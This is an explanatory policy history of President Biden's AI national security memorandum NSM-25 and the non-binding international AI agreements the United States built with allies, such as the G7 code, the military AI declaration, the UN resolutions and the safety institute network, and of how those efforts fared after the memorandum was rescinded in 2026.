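# NSM-25 and US efforts to build international AI governance with allies

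## The agreements the United States built with allies, 2023 to November 2024

NSM-25 was President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum on artificial intelligence (AI), a set of orders to US federal agencies that he signed on 24 October 2024. It had three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use the most advanced AI in national security agencies; and to build, with allies and partners, a shared framework for governing AI internationally. The third objective rested on agreements that American diplomats had put together over the previous twenty months. President Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with his own memorandum, NSPM-11.

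Trump could do this alone because a presidential memorandum needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can withdraw it without one. The president uses powers the office already has under the Constitution and existing statutes to tell agencies how to use theirs. Agencies have to comply, but foreign governments do not. A US statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress. It can bind companies and citizens as well as the government, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. A treaty, in the constitutional sense, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present and binds the country towards other states under international law.

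The international agreements behind NSM-25 had even less legal force, because all of them were non-binding. A government that ignores such an agreement breaks no international law, and the other signatories cannot take it to court, though it risks its standing with them. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped develop one of these texts, and Jenks, an Army law-of-war adviser, wrote that the text "does not add to or alter the obligations of the endorsing States" (Steene and Jenks 2023). Non-binding agreements appeal to a US administration because governments that would never accept a treaty will sign them. They are also quick to join, since they need no Senate vote or years of ratification, but just as quick to leave.

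The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the fact sheet released with NSM-25, lists what the administration saw as its achievements abroad: a G7 code of conduct, statements of principle at two AI safety summits, a declaration on military AI with 56 signatories, and a UN resolution that China co-sponsored. A network of government testing institutes held its first meeting a month later.

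### The Hiroshima Process and the G7 Code of Conduct

The G7 consists of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, it began joint work on advanced AI, called the Hiroshima Process. The main product came out on 30 October 2023, the same day Biden issued his executive order on AI, as VentureBeat noted in *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.

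The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary guidance that governments wrote for the organisations developing the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse the code. In their statement released the same day as the code (2023), the G7 leaders promised to review and update it as the technology changed.

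CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by a US policy research group, summarises the Code's eleven actions. Before release, a developer should identify and reduce a system's risks, which in practice means having people attack it to see what goes wrong. After release, the developer should keep watching for vulnerabilities and misuse. It should also report publicly on what the system can and cannot do, share information about risks with governments and other developers, and adopt a policy for managing those risks. The sixth action is security controls, which matter most for a model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run it. The seventh is content provenance, which means watermarks or other signals that let people recognise AI-made material. The last four, which are further from a laboratory's daily work, are safety research, AI for global problems such as climate and health,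 technical standards, and safeguards for training data.

Developers should apply all this in line with a "risk-based approach", giving riskier systems more care, though they decide how much more. The Code also prohibits harmful applications that undermine democratic values or human rights, according to the summary of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Because the Code is voluntary, this prohibition amounts to strong advice, and the G7 appointed no inspector and set no penalty.

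Endorsing the Code was easy for the companies that mattered, because seven American developers had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. One of them, Inflection AI, welcomed the Code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* because it built on those commitments and extended them beyond the United States. Washington and its partners had turned promises that a few American firms made at home into a common expectation for developers everywhere, which is probably the best way to understand the Code. The G7's digital ministers then made it part of a wider policy package on 1 December 2023. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) calls that package a promising signal of international alignment. That is fair if alignment means agreement on what governments recommended, since the package did not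 change their laws.

### The Political Declaration on military AI

The Code did not cover militaries. The United States wrote a separate text for them, initially on its own. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. There, on 16 February, the State Department unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It contained twelve recommended practices, which the department had drawn largely from existing Pentagon and NATO policy.

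The Declaration's timing had to do with a rival proposal for a treaty to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaign groups had been pressing for such a treaty for years at expert talks in Geneva, where every decision needs consensus. The United States opposed a binding treaty and held that existing law was adequate. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the *American Journal of International Law*'s account of the launch, quotes a Stop Killer Robots official who called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was less critical, but the association's experts also thought the text did not adequately address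 autonomous weapons.

By late October 2023, the State Department had not announced an endorsement by any other country. One obstacle was a clause in the first version that would have kept AI out of the use of nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop reported in *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. Some governments thought the clause implied acceptance of nuclear weapons themselves and would not sign, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The State Department dropped the clause.

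Endorsements then came quickly. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and by 13 November there were 46, counting the United States. The total reached 54 by March 2024, 56 when Biden signed NSM-25, and 58 by the end of 2024. The version these states endorsed omitted the earlier clause on nuclear weapons. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, called the new version broadly successful but urged the government to seek agreement on the missing nuclear norms.

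More than half of the endorsing states were European, but Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic also joined. China did not, as Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post* in November 2023. India, Russia and Saudi Arabia are also missing from the list of endorsers for that month in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Some secondary accounts count China among the endorsers. They may be confusing the Declaration with the "call to action" from the same summit in The Hague, a much vaguer document that China did support.

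The endorsing states agreed to ten measures, lettered A to J in the final text. Under measure A, states should make their armed forces adopt the other nine, which fall into three groups of three.

- **Oversight (B, C and D).** States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure that their forces use AI in line with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences. States should also minimise "unintended" bias. The adjective is deliberate: Steene and Jenks point out that an army might want a promotion-screening tool to favour air defence officers, say, if it is short of them.
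- **Accountability (E, F and G).** Personnel should exercise appropriate care, and defence staff should be able to audit how a system came about, including its data sources. The people who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to judge it, so that they do not fall into automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine's recommendation without thinking.
- **Assurance (H, I and J).** Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses. Militaries should test it rigorously within those uses and throughout its life, and keep the ability to disengage it or switch it off when it behaves in ways nobody intended.

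Measure H matters more than it seems, because a system can't be tested without a defined use to test it against. A general-purpose system that officers use for whatever task comes up would therefore escape measure I as well. The term "military AI capabilities" is also broad, covering weapons, intelligence analysis, decision support and even payroll software.

The Declaration has few provisions on compliance. Endorsing states agree to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. The audits in measure F are internal; Steene and Jenks explain that the measure does not require a state to show the documentation to anyone outside its own defence establishment. An ally that wanted to know whether another ally tested its targeting software would have to ask, with no guarantee of an answer.

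The administration did try to put the Declaration into practice. On 19 and 20 March 2024 the State Department hosted a first plenary, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) has the most detailed account. Of the 60 governments, 46 had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers. They set up a working group for each of the Declaration's three groups of measures. The United States and Bahrain led the one on assurance, Canada and Portugal the one on accountability, and Austria the one on oversight. Pentagon staff showed the delegates how to use the department's online toolkit for responsible AI. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense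 that the point was to show "this is not just a piece of paper".

Austria endorsed the Declaration while being a leading advocate of binding rules on autonomous weapons. In November 2024 it put forward a UN resolution to widen the talks on them. It evidently did not think that endorsing the American text ruled out a treaty, and the text itself is "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. This weakens the campaigners' charge that the Declaration would prevent a treaty, but it does not settle the matter, since the United States continued to oppose one. The working groups could help a defence ministry that wanted to comply and did not know how, but they had no means of finding one that had signed and done nothing.

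### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The G7 and the Declaration's endorsers were limited groups of countries. At the United Nations, the administration wanted every country's support, so it left military AI out. A senior official told reporters that this was a "purposeful choice" in pursuit of consensus, Breaking Defense reported.

The United States circulated its draft resolution, A/78/L.49, in March 2024 with 54 other sponsors. By the time the General Assembly adopted it on 21 March, as resolution 78/265, China had joined and there were more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, without a vote. This means no member objected strongly enough to demand a vote, but not necessarily that all 193 actively supported the text. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the American representative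 said her country had engaged with over 120 others on the wording.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) calls on member states to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI through funding, infrastructure, training and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It also encourages states to promote a long list of safety measures, including testing before deployment, ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and incidents, watermarks or labels where feasible, protection of personal data, and human review of automated decisions. In its firmest language, the Assembly calls on all states to refrain from using, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

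Like other resolutions of this kind, the General Assembly's resolution is a non-binding recommendation, and it did not even request a progress report. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), in the *American Journal of International Law*, notes that the resolution set goals and principles but created no rules and started no process towards a binding instrument. The resolution was useful to Washington because it adopted the language of Biden's executive order, "safe, secure and trustworthy".

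China responded three months later with its own resolution. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which had over 140 sponsors, including the United States. Like the American resolution, it was adopted by consensus and covers only civilian AI. It focuses on closing the gap between rich and poor countries through financing, technical assistance, joint laboratories, training centres and open-source software, and lacks the American text's list of safety measures. It mentions human rights only in general terms and omits the call to stop using systems that violate them. It goes further than the American resolution in asking the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face and make recommendations, though that report would cover needs and would not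 check anyone's conduct.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its role, ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He also attacked a rule the US Treasury had just proposed to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and Fu said the American measures did not foster one. The American resolution had already used the same phrase, but it recognised the need for such an environment, while the Chinese resolution called upon the international community to provide it. Each government had co-sponsored the other's resolution, but they could still mean different things by the phrase. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic", which also describes the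 American one.

### From Bletchley to the institute network

The last of the agreements came out of a series of summits on the safety of advanced AI. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognising that the most advanced models could pose serious risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. At the time of the summit, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, a public body with technical staff to test such models, and the United States, Japan and Singapore soon had institutes too.

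South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced several texts, and they are easy to mix up because the signatories differ:

| Text | Who signed | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | General principles, with support for the G7 Code and for safety institutes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | The same ten countries and the EU | Cooperation between institutes on the science of AI safety |
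| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, for a wider circle |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Voluntary risk management by developers |

China signed none of the three government texts. Palayer and Bruun say its reasons for staying out of the ministerial statement are unclear, and mention speculation that the summit looked too Western. One Chinese company, Zhipu, joined the corporate commitments.

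The network came from the second text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Its signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they agreed to support their safety institutes, share resources and data, improve research methods and work towards international standards. The EU and US bodies had already agreed in April 2024 to develop evaluation tools together, according to the Atlantic Council.

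The United States convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 and became the network's chair. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the earlier statement in Seoul. Germany and Italy, which had signed it, were not members in their own right, and China was not a member. The institutes agreed to work on research, testing, common guidance and bringing in countries with less technical capacity.

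Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up about a text it was given. This was a pilot to find out whether institutes with different methods would get comparable results from the same model, so it did not need to cover the dangers that governments had met at Bletchley to discuss. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, far less than the industry spent on training a single leading model. The largest part was South Korea's $7.2 million over four years.

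The International Network of AI Safety Institutes imposed no rules on its members, so there was no compliance to check. Unlike the other agreements, it had staff who could run tests and compare their results with those of other institutes. Governments employed these staff and set their budgets. The staff met in San Francisco two weeks after Trump, who had vowed to undo Biden's AI policy, won the presidential election.

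## What NSM-25 ordered, and how it dealt with China

Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before Trump won the 2024 election, and the deadlines most important to foreign policy fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is 21 pages long. Most of those pages concern the US government's own affairs, such as hiring, computing power, procurement and the testing of AI models. The memorandum covers international governance in one paragraph among the objectives and a section of about a page near the end.

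### The third objective and the State Department's strategy

Section 2(c) of NSM-25 directs the government to "continue cultivating" a framework for international AI governance with "a wide range of allies and partners". It also says the United States should judge its success not only by its technological lead but also by its leadership in "developing effective global norms" and its part in institutions rooted in international law, human rights and democratic values. By that standard, the country could fail even if its companies stayed ahead. But Biden didn't specify how to measure success, such as by counting the countries that signed up or checking whether they complied. The standard was a statement of priorities, and a successor with different priorities could ignore it.

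Section 5 cites two precedents for American leadership: the regimes against the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the governance of the internet, which governments share with companies, engineers and civil society. Nonproliferation rests on binding treaties and, for nuclear and chemical weapons, on inspectors. The internet runs largely on technical standards that people adopt because their networks would not connect otherwise. The AI agreements of 2023 and 2024 had no inspectors, and a country could ignore them without being cut off from any network. Biden wrote that AI would need "new global norms and coordination mechanisms" and that the United States should help to craft them, but he did not choose between the two models.

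Section 5 sets four aims for American diplomacy: safer and more trustworthy AI systems worldwide, the promotion of democratic values, the prevention of misuse in national security, and "equitable access to AI's benefits". The section's only order gave the State Department 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to write a strategy for advancing international norms on AI. It was to work with the Pentagon, the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, the US mission to the United Nations and USAID, the foreign aid agency.

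The strategy had to cover relations with allies and partners, both one to one and in larger groups, and an approach to the UN, the G7 and technical organisations. It also had to include guidance on engaging with competitors. On military and intelligence uses, it was to advance the practices in NSM-25 itself and the measures in the Political Declaration. And the norms it promoted had to be as consistent as possible with existing texts:

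- Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, and a White House budget office memorandum, M-24-10, on how civilian agencies use AI;
- the G7 Code of Conduct;
- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies;
- the American-led UN resolution, which NSM-25 cites by its draft number, A/78/L.49;
- other frameworks that the United States supported, with the Political Declaration as the example.

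Michael Depp, who helped annotate the memorandum line by line in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), thought this consistency essential because other governments had already accepted most of these texts. But the list begins with American domestic policy, which was a weakness because Trump's party platform promised to revoke the executive order. The State Department therefore had to base its strategy partly on a document that might be revoked before the strategy was finished. The list does not name China's UN resolution of July 2024. The United States had co-sponsored that resolution, so the last item could be read to include it, but did not have to be.

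Section 5 also omits the institute network. The memorandum covers the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, in section 3.3, on domestic risks. That section makes the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and has it lead voluntary, unclassified tests of the most advanced models before release. On a White House press call the evening before the launch, officials described NSM-25 as the institute's "formal charter". The memorandum did not direct the institute to work with its foreign counterparts, though the network's first meeting was four weeks away.

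Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, nevertheless presented that meeting as part of the same policy. In *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he said that American companies did not want 193 national standards and that working out common ones with allies was an objective of the memorandum. That may well have been the intention, but the public text does not order it, so the Commerce Department could have left the network without disobeying anything in that text.

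These are the deadlines that bore on the third objective:

| Due date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | State Department | Strategy on international AI norms |
| 23 March 2025 (150 days) | Pentagon | Study of joint AI development with select allies |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | US AI Safety Institute | Voluntary tests of at least two advanced models; guidance for developers |
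| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | State, Pentagon, Commerce and other agencies | First yearly report to the president on carrying out NSM-25 |

Vivek Chilukuri, who directed CNAS's technology programme, wrote the day after the signing that agencies often resist reform and that the memorandum's goals would depend on the next administration's support. Industry and civil liberties groups focused more on the memorandum's domestic provisions. ITI, a technology trade association, praised the prominent role for the AI Safety Institute, while the American Civil Liberties Union objected that security agencies were "left to police themselves" (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024, *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*).

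### A smaller circle for joint development

Section 4.1(h) and (i) order the Pentagon's study, which concerns far fewer countries than section 5. The premise is that allies give the United States an advantage over its competitors, so Washington should develop and deploy AI together with "select allies and partners". Biden told the Pentagon to work with the State Department and the Director of National Intelligence to assess whether this was feasible, but he did not order any joint system. The study was to propose countries, forums in which to approach them, joint projects, ways to test the results at the right level of secrecy, and existing programmes to build on.

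Section 5, by contrast, extends to the United Nations and calls for benefits worldwide. The difference is reasonable, because a norm against careless use of AI benefits from every country that accepts it, while each additional user of a shared intelligence tool increases the risk of a leak. But it meant that a government could be a full partner in agreeing rules and still have no claim to the technology.

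Even the small circle of allies faced obstacles. Noah Greene of CNAS pointed out that American regulations still prevented the direct sharing of some AI-enabled systems with allies, and suggested exempting some European allies. Because joint weapons projects are notoriously slow, he also proposed starting with cheaper, simpler systems. Ali Plucinski, an analyst at the risk consultancy RANE, told The Japan Times that countries outside the circle would probably feel pressure to give their own agencies similar AI tools for fear of falling behind.

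### The competitor without a name

The public text never mentions China. It refers to "competitors" or "strategic competitors", who are working hard to catch up, have made AI a top priority and have used espionage, investment schemes and research partnerships to obtain American science. Intelligence officials had to review their priorities to spot such threats to the AI industry sooner. A classified annex covers, among other things, how to counter adversaries' use of AI. It evidently contained orders of its own, since agencies had to include them in their yearly reports. Because the annex is classified, nobody outside the government can say how much of NSM-25 was about China.

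Officials spoke more openly about China in person. On the press call they named it as the rival that might surprise the United States. When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington on 24 October, he took "a moment to speak about the PRC [People's Republic of China] specifically". He recalled that China had co-sponsored the American resolution at the UN and that the two governments had held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May. He said the United States should always be willing to talk, but that the talks had not reduced American concern about China's use of AI for repression at home, for disinformation and against the security of America and its allies.

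Naming China in a speech but not in the formal order has an obvious diplomatic use. The memorandum told the State Department to work out how to engage competitors, and many of the countries the US hoped to win over trade heavily with China. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* says plainly that most of the text sets out how to outcompete China, with a few provisions that might support diplomacy.

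### Geneva, Lima and the nuclear rule

The Geneva meeting on 14 May 2024 was the first between the US and Chinese governments devoted to AI. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold it when they met near San Francisco the previous November. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists American officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, and Chinese officials from the foreign and science ministries, the internet regulator and other bodies. Neither list includes a defence ministry, which limited what the delegations could settle about weapons.

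Both governments called the talks constructive. The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry, the Associated Press reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). Neither side announced an agreement or a date for a second round. Commenting on the order to write guidance on competitors, Bill Drexel of CNAS called AI an area of rare dialogue with China that had so far produced no tangible action.

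CSIS thought nuclear weapons had probably come up in Geneva. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which Biden's staff published alongside NSM-25, forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The State Department had dropped a nuclear clause from the Political Declaration to win signatures, but Biden could set rules for US agencies without other countries' agreement. The framework also orders that military AI "shall adhere" to the Political Declaration, which made the declaration an instruction to US forces even though it did not bind the United States towards other countries. However, a committee of deputies from the national security agencies could amend the framework, and the framework gave no one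 a right to sue.

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). According to the same readout, they also agreed on the need to address AI's risks, improve its safety and develop military AI prudently. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, published both governments' accounts in *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. Both include the nuclear statement and the hope for more cooperation, but the Chinese account leaves out AI safety and military AI. The nuclear statement was therefore the only specific point on the dangers of AI that both governments published.

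The Lima sentence was more than Geneva had achieved, but it appeared only in two press summaries, with no definition of human control and no way to check it. It is also narrower than the rule in the American framework. Under the Lima sentence, an AI system could warn a president of incoming missiles without human involvement, as long as a human decided how to respond. The framework also requires a person to stay involved in producing the warning.

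At the same meeting, Xi said a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences", which NHPR (2024) noted was a criticism of American export controls on chips. The phrase was the Biden administration's own term for guarding a few technologies very strictly. Sullivan's team was meanwhile urging Trump's team to keep the controls.

### The case that leadership and consensus fit together

Xi's complaint was predictable. For the third objective, it was harder to predict whether countries friendly to the United States would accept American rules for AI while Washington decided who could buy the chips.

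Sullivan argued that the two policies supported each other. He said the United States could not lead the world if people did not trust its systems, so safety standards and tests before release would win customers as well as prevent harm. China was offering other countries digital infrastructure that he said enabled surveillance and censorship and left them open to coercion. He wanted Washington to offer "a more attractive path" before those countries relied so heavily on Chinese systems that switching would be expensive. He called his approach "protect and promote", which meant keeping the most advanced technology away from rivals and helping everyone else adopt AI. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS broadly agreed but thought American products would have to be clearly better as well as meet good standards, because China could undercut American firms on price.

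CSIS thought NSM-25 would also help US relations with close allies. In October 2022 the administration had imposed sweeping controls on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its written justification dealt with China's military, especially weapons of mass destruction, and some allies found that incomplete as a reason to reverse 25 years of trade policy. NSM-25 added that Washington considered leadership in the most advanced AI vital to its security. When Gregory Allen of CSIS suggested to Buchanan that this explanation would have helped two years earlier, Buchanan answered "Maybe". He said that Sullivan had given a speech on the subject shortly before the controls came out, and that Japan and the Netherlands had later restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment.

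Those two examples are the best evidence for the administration's case, since both governments accepted commercial losses. But they were joining controls on China, and the reasons for denying China the chips do little to persuade an ally that is restricted too.

Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS raised that problem the day after NSM-25 came out, in a comment on section 2(c). Gertz found the commitment to international governance encouraging, but wrote that recent American controls had made several countries worry that Washington would decide alone who got advanced AI. Some had begun to build "sovereign AI", meaning systems that depend less on American technology. Gertz argued that to lead, the United States would have to show that it would not use export controls to "hoard AI capabilities".

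### The AI diffusion rule

Sullivan had announced in his speech a forthcoming "global approach to AI diffusion", developed through a year of conversations with allies and industry. It would govern exports of the most advanced chips and give countries broad access to computing power just behind the cutting edge. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule also extended the controls to the weights of some AI models (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*).

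The AI diffusion rule sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, and companies based there, could import advanced chips fairly freely. These partners were ten EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The existing strict controls stayed in place for China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. Exporters could still sell everywhere else, but under conditions and limits, according to another law firm's summary, Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

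The United States had a serious reason to restrict friendly countries. The press had reported large-scale smuggling of AI chips into China, and a control that covers only the final buyer fails if someone elsewhere resells the goods. In December, Buchanan quoted a saying from his Commerce colleagues, "you don't dam half a river", and said the government wanted above all to keep chips from reaching China through such resale.

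But the middle group, which could not buy AI hardware on the same terms as Germany or Japan, included many of the countries that had helped to build the American agreements on AI. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in it, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. Fourteen of the seventeen were NATO allies. Of the four governments that had led the Political Declaration's working groups with the United States, only Canada was on the favoured list. Austria, Bahrain and Portugal were in the middle group, as were Kenya and Singapore, both founding members of the institute network. Singapore's institute had just tested a model jointly with the American and British institutes.

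The European Commission objected the same day. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The commissioners had already told the Biden administration of their concerns, so its conversations with allies had not produced agreement. They looked forward to dealing with the next administration. Researchers feared for plans to train AI models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). In February, members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the EU's single market into tiers and endangered its common approach to AI, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions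 on Advanced Integrated Circuits* of tension within the Union and more strain on technological cooperation with the United States.

These reactions support Gertz's point about trust. They are weaker evidence that the rule damaged the agreements, because the complaints were mainly about trade and access to computing power, and the commissioners still hoped for a secure transatlantic supply chain. The rule conflicts more clearly with the text of NSM-25. Biden had told his diplomats in October to promote equitable access to AI's benefits, but in January his Commerce Department ranked countries by how much access they could have.

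The ranking did not last long enough for its effects to be seen. Exporters had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. That month BIS, by then under Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The formal repeal took longer, and CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of favoured countries was still in the federal regulations in late July. No countries were named under the next heading, which was for those that had earned a larger allocation by giving Washington assurances.

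## What became of the agreements after January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The same day, he told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had signed and recommend which to rescind. He left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months, so agencies were still bound by its deadlines even though he might rescind it at any time.

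The State Department's strategy on international AI norms was due on 21 February. By then Trump had revoked the executive order and told the budget office to revise M-24-10, two of the documents the strategy was meant to match. The administration was also dismantling USAID, one of the agencies the department had to work with. It is unclear whether the department ever delivered the strategy. NSM-25 did not require it to publish one, so diplomats could have written a strategy without making it public.

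If they did, it had little visible influence on American diplomacy at the UN. On 27 October 2025, an American delegate addressed the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) opposes any move by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI.

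### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Work under the Political Declaration stopped with the change of administration, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an analysis from early 2026. The United States did not need to withdraw its endorsement, because a non-binding text lapses in practice once nobody organizes further meetings. NSM-25 was still in force, and the framework that Biden's staff had published with it required US forces to adhere to the Declaration, but American diplomats had stopped working on the Declaration with other countries.

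The Pentagon's language on AI also changed. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, released an AI strategy. Just Security points out that the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The strategy limits AI to "any lawful use", which includes the law of war but is looser than the Declaration. An army could arguably obey the law of war without keeping the records of data sources that the Declaration recommends for audits.

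The REAIM summits continued without American leadership. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a 20-point "Blueprint for Action". China declined, mainly because of wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The blueprint was vague about how to carry out its points, so the organisers of the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, wanted a more practical text.

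Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed "Pathways to Action", a joint declaration on military use of AI, far fewer than had signed before. The United States and China did not endorse it, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, and testing and training. Governments would also share information on their national oversight, "where consistent with national security".

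The American refusal accounts for only one of the 25 or so signatures lost since Seoul, and China's for none, because China had not signed there either. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made governments wary of signing joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with the text's more concrete policies. If so, some of the signatures were lost because the document was better, and 35 signatures on it may be worth as much as 60 on the blueprint. It isn't possible to tell from the count which cause mattered more. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not.

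### The votes at the United Nations

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. Military AI was more divisive from the start. South Korea and the Netherlands brought the first resolution on it to the Assembly after the Seoul summit. The United States supported that resolution at the end of 2024 but later joined the opposing side.

| Date | Subject | For–against–abstaining | US vote |
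|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Military AI (resolution 79/239) | Large majority in favour | For |
| December 2025 | Military AI (resolution 80/58) | 167–5–5 | Against |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | Against |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the scientific panel on AI | 117–2–2 | Against |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (committee stage) | 79–57–47 | Against |

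The three votes of December 2025 took place on the same day, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists who opposed each text. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution on military AI. No NATO ally of the United States voted against it or abstained.

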